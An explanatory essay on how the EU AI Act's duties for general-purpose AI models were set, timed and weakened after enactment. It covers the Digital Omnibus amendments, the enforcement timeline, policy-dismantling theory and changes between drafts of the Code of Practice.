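# How rules for general-purpose AI models are delayed, simplified and rolled back after enactment

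## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.

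Chapter V addresses catastrophic risk more directly than any other part of the Act. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon built with a model's help or loss of human control over AI systems. The chapter requires companies with the most capable models to look for serious dangers and reduce them. How much protection it gives depends on both the 2024 text and later developments. Independent experts have written a code of practice that spells out the duties, the European Commission has published guidance on who must follow them, and the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

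The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the duties on model providers unchanged. Only one of its more than forty amendments changes Chapter V, and it concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on the website where the non-profit publishes the Act.

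### Models, systems and high-risk systems

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network. Under the definition in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, it is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. A system is what people use, and the Act defines it roughly as something machine-based that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. For example, ChatGPT is a system that runs a GPT model.

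Under the AI Act, only a system can be "high-risk". The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, divides systems into four risk levels, from banned practices down to uses with minimal or no risk. Its examples of high-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in transport networks. General-purpose models are not on this scale, so a "model with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, is not a kind of high-risk system.

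Suppose a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on a language model that another company trained. The software firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the Digital Omnibus moved the start of its duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The company that trained the language model is the provider of a general-purpose model. Its duties began in August 2025, and no amendment has changed that date. A company that makes both the model and the tool has both sets of duties, each from its own start date.

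A provider is anyone, inside or outside the EU, who develops a model or has one developed and places it on the EU market under their own name, for money or for free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if it is offered through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service, or built into an app. Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a product or service to others, or if that use affects the rights of people in the EU. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and experiment on it for months with few duties under the Act other than notifying the Commission.

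### What every provider owes

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands, with the changes of July 2026 marked. Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties on models, carry no marks. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

1. write technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and keep it up to date;
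2. give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining; and
4. publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

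Model providers must keep the technical documentation ready and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The office does not receive it automatically.

Article 54 also requires companies outside the EU, which include most of the leading developers, to appoint a representative in the EU before they release a model there. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years after release and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, it must stop representing the company and tell the AI Office why.

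Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from having to appoint a representative. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. According to the European Commission, a provider that charges for the model does not qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

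The four duties in Article 53 do little about catastrophic risk. A company could meet all of them and still release a model that helps people make a biological weapon. The duties that would hinder such a release are in Article 55, and they apply to far fewer companies.

### What providers of models with systemic risk owe

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on a model. The definition doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, but both easily fit within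 it.

A model can enter the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that make up training compute. The European Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria it mentions include the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

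The compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest under the procedure in Article 52. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so notification can fall due during training. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The European Commission explains that the extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold and end only if the provider is told that its argument has been accepted. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk.

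Once a model is in this tier, Article 55 requires its provider to do four further things:

1. evaluate the model by standardised and up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
2. assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies; and
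4. protect both the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

These provisions are short for such a large subject. The Act does not list dangerous capabilities, set a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, or require a licence before release. It also leaves open what counts as "adequate" security and how much mitigation is enough. Its definition of a serious incident covers only incidents that have led to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law, so it excludes near misses. For a company deciding whether to release a model, almost everything of practical importance is in documents that rank below the Act.

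### The statute, the Code and the Guidelines

The AI Act binds every provider directly in all member states, without national legislation. Only the Parliament and the Council can rewrite the duties in Articles 53 and 55, on a proposal from the Commission. They have delegated to the Commission the power to change the compute threshold and the annexes that list what the documentation must contain. Such a change can take effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

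The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) sits below the statute. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting such codes written, and independent experts drafted this one after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Transparency and Copyright chapters turn Article 53 into specific steps for all providers. The Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into specific steps, and is the one that names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

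Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Those that do not sign still have the same duties under the Act and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* counts more than 25 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

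The Commission's 2025 Guidelines explain how it interprets the Act's terms, including which models are general-purpose, who counts as the provider, and when a company that modifies another company's model takes on duties of its own. The Commission wrote them alone, after a public consultation, and they are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission states that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, and under Article 88 nobody else may enforce Chapter V. A provider that disagrees with the Guidelines would have to be willing to go to court, and the Commission's interpretation prevails in practice until there is a judgment.

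The resulting arrangement is somewhat awkward because the most binding text is the vaguest, and officials can change the detailed documents without a vote in the Parliament.

### The timetable

Two articles of the Act set the dates. Article 113 sets when each chapter begins to apply, and Article 111 has special rules for products already on the market. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives the amended text of Article 113.

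| Date | What begins | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, but no duties apply yet | Article 113 |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices | Article 113(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to investigate model providers, order measures and impose fines | Article 113, general date |
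| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas (before the amendment: 2 August 2026) | Article 113(c) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products (before the amendment: 2 August 2027) | Article 113(c) |

The Act as originally enacted included the one-year gap between the duties on models and the powers to enforce them, so the gap was not a later concession to industry. No single sentence states it, but it follows from Article 113, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the parts that start earlier. The list includes Chapter V, which contains the duties on models, and the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The Commission's investigative powers, in Articles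 88 to 94, are part of Chapter IX, which is not on the list, so the general date applies to them too.

During that year providers had legal duties, but the Commission could not compel them to comply and held talks with them instead. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the AI Office received information and pressed providers to improve how they assess and reduce risk. Companies that had signed the Code were also promised that the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment immediately. That promise expired on 2 August 2026.

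Since then the Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, with access through a programming interface or to the source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its duties, to mitigate a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation or, as the strongest measure, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission has begun with the mildest of these powers, requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

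Article 101 backs these powers with fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros risks a fine of up to 300 million. Providers can be fined for breaking their duties, for sending the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing it access to a model. The rule that gives small companies the lower of the two figures covers only fines under Article 99, so it does not apply to these fines.

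### Two models, three dates

The transition for older models has the oddest effects of any part of this timetable. For example, two American companies might each have released a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the EU, one in June 2025 and the other in October 2025. In this example, neither company has persuaded the Commission that its model is harmless.

In September 2025 the duties on models have applied for a month. The provider of the June model has until 2 August 2027 to comply for that model, under Article 111(3), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* reproduces. The provider of the October model, which is not out yet, has to appoint its EU representative before release and have its documentation, copyright policy, training summary and risk assessment in place on the day of release. If training has crossed the threshold, or the company knows that it will, the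 two-week period for notification is already running. The Commission can invite either company to talk, but it cannot fine either one or force it to hand over documents.

By September 2026 the Commission can use all of its powers against the October model, whose provider has been subject to the full set of duties for eleven months. If the provider still has not done a proper risk assessment, the breach is continuing and the Commission can fine it. A breach that began and ended before August 2026 is a harder case, because the duty already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

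The June model's position in September 2026 is less clear. Its provider is still inside the transition period, so it has no overdue duties for the Commission to enforce. But Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check compliance, where the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, where it does not need to suspect a breach. On this reading, the AI Office could demand access to the June model, and if the evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could then require mitigation.

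The provider could reasonably argue that the Commission cannot use Article 92 to evaluate an older model before 2 August 2027. Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" without exceptions, and the duty to give the Commission access appears to be one of them. The European Commission has also described the delay more broadly than the article does, telling the public that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these older models. If the Act does not apply to them at all before that date, neither does Article 92. The reading that permits an evaluation fits the purpose of the power better, since an earlier release date does not make a model safer, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision.

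If the June model is still on sale in September 2027, both providers must meet all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, and the Commission can investigate, restrict or fine either of them. But developers replace their leading models quickly, and a provider that withdraws a model released before 2 August 2025 by the start of August 2027 will probably never have to complete the paperwork or the risk assessment for it. The duties apply immediately to any general-purpose model that first reaches the EU market on or after 2 August 2025.

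## Telling delay, simplification, dilution, non-enforcement and repeal apart

Erosion means any change after enactment that reduces what providers must do or the chance that anyone enforces it. The baseline is the law as enacted, including its gaps. The AI Act's transition period for older models is generous, but it doesn't count as erosion because the Parliament and the Council included it in the original text.

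Four questions help to tell the forms of erosion apart: what a provider must do, which providers must do it, from when, and what happens if they don't. Under Article 55, for example, providers of models with systemic risk have had to assess and reduce that risk since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they don't. Anything that weakens a duty must change the answer to at least one of these questions, on paper or in practice.

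| Term | Meaning | Which answer changes | Does the rule's text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | Moving the date on which a duty or a power starts to apply | From when | Yes |
| Simplification | Changing a rule with the stated aim of cutting the cost of compliance while keeping the level of protection | Usually what a provider must do | Yes |
| Dilution | Making the content of a duty less demanding while the duty stays in place | What a provider must do | Yes, in the law or in a code beneath it |
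| Forbearance | A regulator's choice not to use a power that it has | What happens after a breach | No |
| Drift | Loss of effect because the world changes while the text does not | Usually which providers, or what happens after a breach | No |
| Pre-emption | A higher level of government blocking or overriding the rules of a lower one | All four | No, but the lower rule loses its force |
| Repeal | A legislature removing a rule altogether | All four | Yes |

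None of these five terms refers specifically to a change in which providers a rule covers. If the EU raised the compute threshold tenfold, companies whose models stayed above it would have the same obligations as before. For a company whose model fell below it, the effect would be the same as a repeal of Article 55, unless the Commission designated that model individually.

Simplification describes an aim, while the other terms describe what happened to the rule, so a change can be both a simplification and a dilution. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, made such a change to Article 4 of the AI Act. The original article set companies a target of sufficient AI literacy among their staff. The new version requires only measures that support the development of AI literacy, and companies need not guarantee any specific level. The Parliament and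 the Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms, and maintained that the amendments as a whole would not reduce protection. The change is still a dilution, because the same companies now have a less demanding duty.

Simplification's effect on administrative burdens is also much easier to measure than its effect on the level of protection, for which nobody has a comparable unit. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the wider package that includes the Digital Omnibus aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2029.

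### Policy dismantling

Political scientists studied the weakening of rules long before there were any on AI. Bauer, Jordan and colleagues (2012), in *Dismantling Public Policy*, define dismantling as the cutting, reduction, diminution or complete removal of existing policies. Two of the book's contributors, Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill, sort the strategies by whether politicians actually decide to dismantle something and whether they want people to notice. Gravey and Jordan, in *Policy dismantling at EU level*, set out the four combinations:

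- In active dismantling, politicians decide to cut a policy and do so openly. Repeal is the clearest case.
- In arena shifting, they decide to weaken a policy but do it by moving the policy elsewhere, for example to another level of government.
- In dismantling by default, they take no decision and let a policy fall behind events.
- In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts loudly and then don't make them.

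Symbolic dismantling leaves the law as it was, although companies that believe the announcement may stop preparing to comply.

In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) studied 19 EU environmental laws that the Commission or member states had openly targeted for dismantling between 1992 and 2014. They compared successive versions of each law across 47 reforms and coded every change as expansion, status quo or dismantling. Sixteen of the 19 laws lost something, but dismantling was the least frequent direction of change. The 2006 reform of the bathing water rules, for example, removed 26 instruments, such as limits on particular pollutants, and added 10. The rules on shipping waste lost four instruments and gained 30 over two decades.

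That is fairly reassuring about the text of EU laws, at least in one policy area, but less so about their effect, because the coding covered only changes made by legislation and left out enforcement procedures and administrative capacity. In *Many faces of dismantling*, Pollex and Lenschow (2019) found that the Commission had used the technical measures it adopts under the EU's ecolabel and ecodesign laws to ease the pressure on producers, while the structure of the laws stayed fairly stable. The AI Act also leaves much of its content to subordinate documents, so a count of amendments to the Act could miss similar changes in them.

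### Policy drift

Drift can happen without any decision. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, introduced the idea to explain why American social programmes protected people against a shrinking share of the risks they faced, even though most of the programmes had survived the attacks of the 1980s and 1990s. Jobs had become less secure and families less stable, and the programmes had not adapted. Hacker stresses that this failure to adapt is often political. Opponents who cannot repeal a programme may only need to block updates.

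One of Hacker's examples also involves pre-emption. In 1974 Congress passed a law on employee benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Many employers then switched to such plans. As more Americans lost health coverage, the clause increasingly hindered states' attempts to respond. From then on employers only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

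The compute threshold in the AI Act could drift in a similar way. The text still says 10^25 FLOP while developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, so a model below the threshold in 2028 may be more dangerous than one above it in 2024. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, note that lawmakers try to prevent drift with automatic updates, such as linking benefits to inflation. The threshold has no such mechanism, so the Commission has to act if it wants to change the number.

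Hacker distinguishes drift from conversion, in which the people who run a policy redirect it without changing its formal rules. Conversion is easiest where the rules are vague and leave officials a lot of discretion. The short provisions of Article 55 fit that description, and officials could use their discretion to make the duties stricter as well as weaker.

### Why weakening is often quiet

Part of the reason is that repealing Article 55 would take a new EU law, while a regulator can quickly decide not to open an investigation. Hacker argues more generally that where formal change is hard, people who dislike a policy look for ways to change it from within or let it weaken.

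Inaction also attracts less blame than an open attack, which gives opponents something to organise against. When the Commission reviewed the EU's two main nature protection laws, more than 500,000 people responded to its consultation in support of environmental groups, and in December 2016 the Commission declared both laws fit for purpose. Inaction rarely produces such a campaign, because voters would have to work out what would have happened if somebody had updated or enforced the rule. Galvin and Hacker observe that blocking an update is harder to trace to anyone than a formal revision.

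Calling cuts "simplification" can also help win support for them. In 2004, six governments that were coordinating their turns in the Council presidency got member states to agree on a single list of EU laws to cut back, after earlier lists had failed to win enough support. Gravey and Jordan credit the word "simplification" with winning over more countries.

Governments sometimes weaken rules openly, though. Politicians avoid cutting pensions openly because the losers are numerous and know exactly what they have lost. Safety rules for AI models are different, since the costs fall on a few companies and the benefit, a lower chance of disaster, is spread over everyone. Environmental law spreads costs and benefits in a similar way, and politicians have often attacked it in public and claimed credit for doing so. Even non-enforcement can be popular. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015) reports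 a survey experiment in Bogotá in which 60% of poor voters thought a candidate who promised not to enforce laws that the poor often break, such as those on street vending, served their interests, compared with 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce them.

### Four hard cases

The Commission's power to fine never had an earlier start date, so the one-year gap between the duties on models and that power was not a postponement. If the Digital Omnibus had moved the start from August 2026 to August 2027, that would have been a postponement, even with every duty intact. Holland defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". The Commission's talks with providers during the first year don't fit that definition, because a government that cannot yet punish a violation is not being lenient. Since August 2026, when the power to fine began, the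 same restraint would count as forbearance.

An understaffed regulator is harder to classify. If the AI Office has too few people to check what providers send it, the text of the rule is unchanged but the office is less likely to catch a breach. If the work has outgrown the staff, this is drift, and Galvin and Hacker's examples include a fall in the number of inspectors relative to their task. If the office has enough staff but holds back, it is forbearance. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, proposes ways to tell governments that are unable to enforce from those that are unwilling, but the two can be hard to separate because a government may underfund a regulator precisely so that it cannot act. An office that never had enough staff is a separate case, because its enforcement was weak from the start and has not eroded.

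A law can cut paperwork and add enforcement powers at the same time, as the Digital Omnibus did. It reduced what companies must enter in an EU database about systems that are used in sensitive areas but that they have judged not to be high-risk. It also widened the AI Office's powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When Gravey and Jordan studied environmental laws, they did not let an expansion in one place cancel a cut in another. That seems right as a default, because a gain makes up for a loss only if both affect the same risk. Here companies must still document their judgement and show it to national authorities on request, so the authorities probably lose little from the shorter entry. Researchers and journalists who rely on the database lose more information, and the AI Office's wider powers do not restore it.

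Correcting a drafting error is not erosion if it restores the rule the legislature meant to adopt, even if companies then have less to do than the faulty text required. But the evidence of the mistake should come from the time of enactment, such as another article that contradicts the faulty one, because otherwise anyone could call an unwelcome duty an error. One of the 2026 changes that the European Union labelled a "technical correction" extends protection. It amends the civil aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take full account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

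### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models in a year, all without a proper risk assessment. The law covers 80% of them. The regulator detects half of the breaches among the covered models and penalises half of those it detects. The chance that a careless release leads to a penalty is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2,

so developers can expect penalties for 4 of the 20 models. Halving any one of the three factors has the same effect:

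- half the coverage: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1
- half the detection: 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1
- half the penalties: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.1

In each case the expected number of penalties falls from 4 to 2. Halving any one factor halves the product, whatever the starting numbers. Raising a threshold, cutting inspectors and letting offenders off can therefore reduce expected penalties by the same amount, although only the change to the threshold has to appear in a legal text. Smaller cuts also compound, so reducing each factor by a fifth gives 0.64 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.1, roughly half the original figure.

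If the penalty is 100 million euros, the expected cost of a careless release falls from 20 million to 10 million. A company that saves 15 million by skipping the assessment would have lost 5 million on average before the change and would gain 5 million after it.

The calculation leaves out other reasons companies comply, such as fear for their reputation, requests from customers, or staff who think the risks are real, and many companies have signed the Code without having to. A lower chance of a fine may change little for such companies. The calculation also treats all models alike, although dropping the most capable half from the law would be far worse than dropping the other half. It also doesn't capture dilution, since all three factors can stay the same while the rule achieves much less, for example if a two-page risk assessment becomes enough to comply.

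### A test for correction and erosion

There is a good case for changing rules after enactment. Lawmakers knew less about AI models when they wrote the AI Act than they do now, and some of what they expected did not happen. Technical standards for high-risk systems, for instance, arrived late, which made compliance more burdensome than planned. Rules that a legislature refuses to revise will also drift, so leaving the text alone does not guarantee protection. Revision can also add duties, as when the Digital Omnibus banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a use that had spread since 2024.

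So it would be a mistake to treat every amendment as a retreat. The Digital Omnibus itself contains the beginnings of a test. Under a new paragraph in Article 2, the Commission may limit some requirements for AI in regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent or higher protection, and only if the limitation "does not reduce the overall level of protection". A version for any rule on AI models could have two conditions. A change that relaxes a rule is a correction if:

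1. it responds to evidence about how the rule works, or to an error in it, that people outside the government and the affected companies can check; and
2. a provider that wanted to do what the rule was written to prevent would find it no easier after the change, taking all four questions together.

A change that fails either condition is erosion. High costs can satisfy the first condition but not the second. Suppose the EU raised the compute threshold because the old one covered many harmless models. That would be a correction if the Commission individually designated the dangerous models below the new threshold, and erosion if it did not.

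The second condition is the difficult one to apply, because it requires judging releases that have not happened, and the companies hold much of the relevant evidence. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the change, because they can usually explain what they expect it to do.

Erosion in this sense can still be justified. The postponement of the rules for high-risk systems meets the first condition, because anyone could see that the standards were missing, but it fails the second, because providers can go without the required safeguards for longer. A legislature may reasonably prefer this temporary loss of protection to enforcing rules that companies do not yet know how to follow.

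## How the Code of Practice turned broad duties into specific ones

Article 55 leaves many practical questions open for a company about to release a model with systemic risk, such as which risks to look for, whether outsiders have to test the model, and how many days count as "undue delay" in reporting a serious incident. The AI Office needs the same answers, because without them it would struggle to prove that a company had breached its duties.

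For ordinary products, EU law usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat its product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The Commission had not requested a standard for the duties on models when they began in August 2025, so the Code fills the gap in the meantime.

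Codes of practice came into the Act late. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had proposed them in its opening position. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments circulated an informal paper that opposed untested rules for these models and suggested mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. The idea probably passed from that paper into the Act during the closed talks in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled the final text. The negotiators kept the duties short and left much of the argument about their content for later.

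### Who wrote the Code

The AI Office organised the drafting and chose 13 independent experts as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance. In a statement on the finished safety chapter, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters call themselves "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking".

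Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025 and took comments on each. The March draft was about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May and three weeks before the duties began.

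Model providers had better access to the chairs than anyone else. The chairs held separate workshops for them, while most other participants attended large online meetings where few people could speak. The Act partly supports this unequal treatment, since Article 56(3) lets the AI Office invite providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society groups, academics and other companies may only "support the process".

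Drafting the code was in effect a second negotiation over the law, and the companies had a stronger position than in the first. The chairs could adopt rules that most participants disliked. But a voluntary code is of little use if the leading developers don't sign it, so the companies could threaten to refuse, which they cannot do with a statute. Torchio and Goodger (2025) report in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a study for the European Policy Centre, that industry, and foreign companies in particular, repeatedly made that threat.

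### What changed between the drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had 36 pages, many of them with boxes of open questions. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed five weeks later with 66 pages and a set of performance indicators. One indicator would have given outside testers access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Others measured little more than paperwork, such as the percentage of risk levels for which a company had written down a forecast. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the indicators and told participants not to expect them back.

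The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. The drop is weak evidence of how strict the Code is, because the chairs merged many commitments. The wording of particular measures is better evidence.

| Measure | November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of systemic risks | Six risks | Five risks, plus "additional risks for consideration" | Four risks, plus a duty to look for others | Diluted for discrimination, nearly unchanged for catastrophic risk |
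| External evaluation | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | "limited to a subset of the systemic risks" | Outside evaluators by default, with two exemptions | Diluted, then strengthened |
| Risk thresholds | A level "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" | A level "considered unacceptable" | Measurable criteria that each provider sets in advance | Clarified and somewhat strengthened |
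| Incident reports | "serious incidents and near-misses", with no deadline in days | Near-misses optional, still no deadline in days | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Strengthened on timing |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and reports | The same "or similar documents" | Summaries, and only where needed | Diluted |
| Reports to the AI Office | "ahead of the decisions they pertain to" | "by the time they place" the model on the market | By the time of release | Diluted |

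**The list of systemic risks** determines what every signatory has to assess. The first draft listed automated AI research separately. In December it became an example under "loss of human oversight", which made little difference. "Persuasion and manipulation" was narrowed to "large-scale, harmful manipulation", and the chairs removed vaguer concerns such as the oversimplification of knowledge.

The March draft of the Code dropped discrimination from its main list of risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, objected that the list omitted discrimination and privacy, although a recital of the Act mentions both. Torchio and Goodger say discrimination was demoted in the second draft, but that draft still has "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among its five main risks.

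The final text removed the optional tier. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The risks most likely to kill large numbers of people were on the mandatory list in every draft. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a provider can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not systemic and stop assessing it. The first two drafts did not allow this.

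**External evaluation** was the most disputed of these measures. The first draft had no fixed exemptions, but it left open how much testing was "sufficient". The second draft exempted a provider from using outside assessors for a given risk if it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market and it had the expertise to do the work itself. A large developer with a good safety team and a fairly ordinary model could have skipped outside assessment entirely. The chairs said that providers had called the original measure onerous and feared it would become a system of pre-approval, while other participants wanted mandatory testing.

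Critics disagreed about the third draft's rules on external assessment. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that companies could still avoid it by citing their own expertise or a "similarly safe" model. *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, from the German think tank cep, added that such exemptions favour dominant companies, which can more easily do audits in-house. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft much weaker than the first, but found external assessment harder to avoid than in the December draft. interface's *Position Statement* proposed requiring external assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor.

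The final text came fairly close to that proposal. Having good in-house experts no longer exempts a provider. A provider can do without outside evaluators only if it cannot find a qualified one, or if its model is about as safe as one whose compliance with the Code is already established. To claim similarity, the provider needs comparable benchmark results and detailed knowledge of the other model's design, which it will usually have only for its own models or for open ones. Torchio and Goodger think the similarity exemption may matter little for new releases, because companies want those to stand out. It may matter more for the frequent small updates between them. The measure is clearly stronger than it was in December, and it has a firmer rule but more exemptions than it did in November.

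**Risk thresholds** are the levels at which a company must stop or add safeguards. The first draft would have let a company that had reached one of its own stopping points continue after "the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". The second draft removed that option and required the company to show that it was keeping the risk below the unacceptable level. This mattered more than replacing the word "intolerable" with "unacceptable", which changed little.

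The December draft also called for thresholds on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but only "where possible". The final text lets each provider set its own threshold, which it must define in advance and in measurable terms, and the provider may release a model only if the remaining risks are acceptable by that definition. This makes it harder to change the threshold just before a launch. Two signatories can still set different thresholds, which no draft had firmly ruled out.

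**Incident reporting** rules became stricter on timing but narrower in scope. The first draft covered near-misses, while the second only encouraged companies to report them. The chairs said this change resolved a discrepancy within the first draft. Neither draft set a deadline in days, and the second stated only that signatories "understand what constitutes undue delay".

Measure 9.3 of the final text sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A regulator can check whether a provider met a fixed deadline much more easily than whether it reported without "undue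 delay".

**Publication** of safety documents is the clearest example of dilution. Under the first draft, signatories would have published their general frameworks for managing risk and their safety reports on individual models. The December draft let them publish "similar documents (such as model cards or system cards)" instead, which most leading developers already did. The chairs wrote that they had "eased disclosure requirements" after providers called publishing full reports overly burdensome and beyond what the Act requires. They also cited a permission to redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft already included that in almost the same words, so the easing came from the substitution.

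The final text reduced publication further. Signatories must publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A model that is similarly safe to an existing one needs no published summary. The AI Office still gets the full documents, but outside researchers, journalists and competitors, who might have noticed a weak risk assessment, see less.

**Reports to the AI Office** also come later than the chairs first planned. The November draft would have had companies send the office each model report before deciding on release. Providers worried that this implied they needed approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release and encouraged companies to report two weeks earlier. The final text kept the release-day deadline. Torchio and Goodger call this dangerous because the regulator may learn of a new capability only when the public already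 has it.

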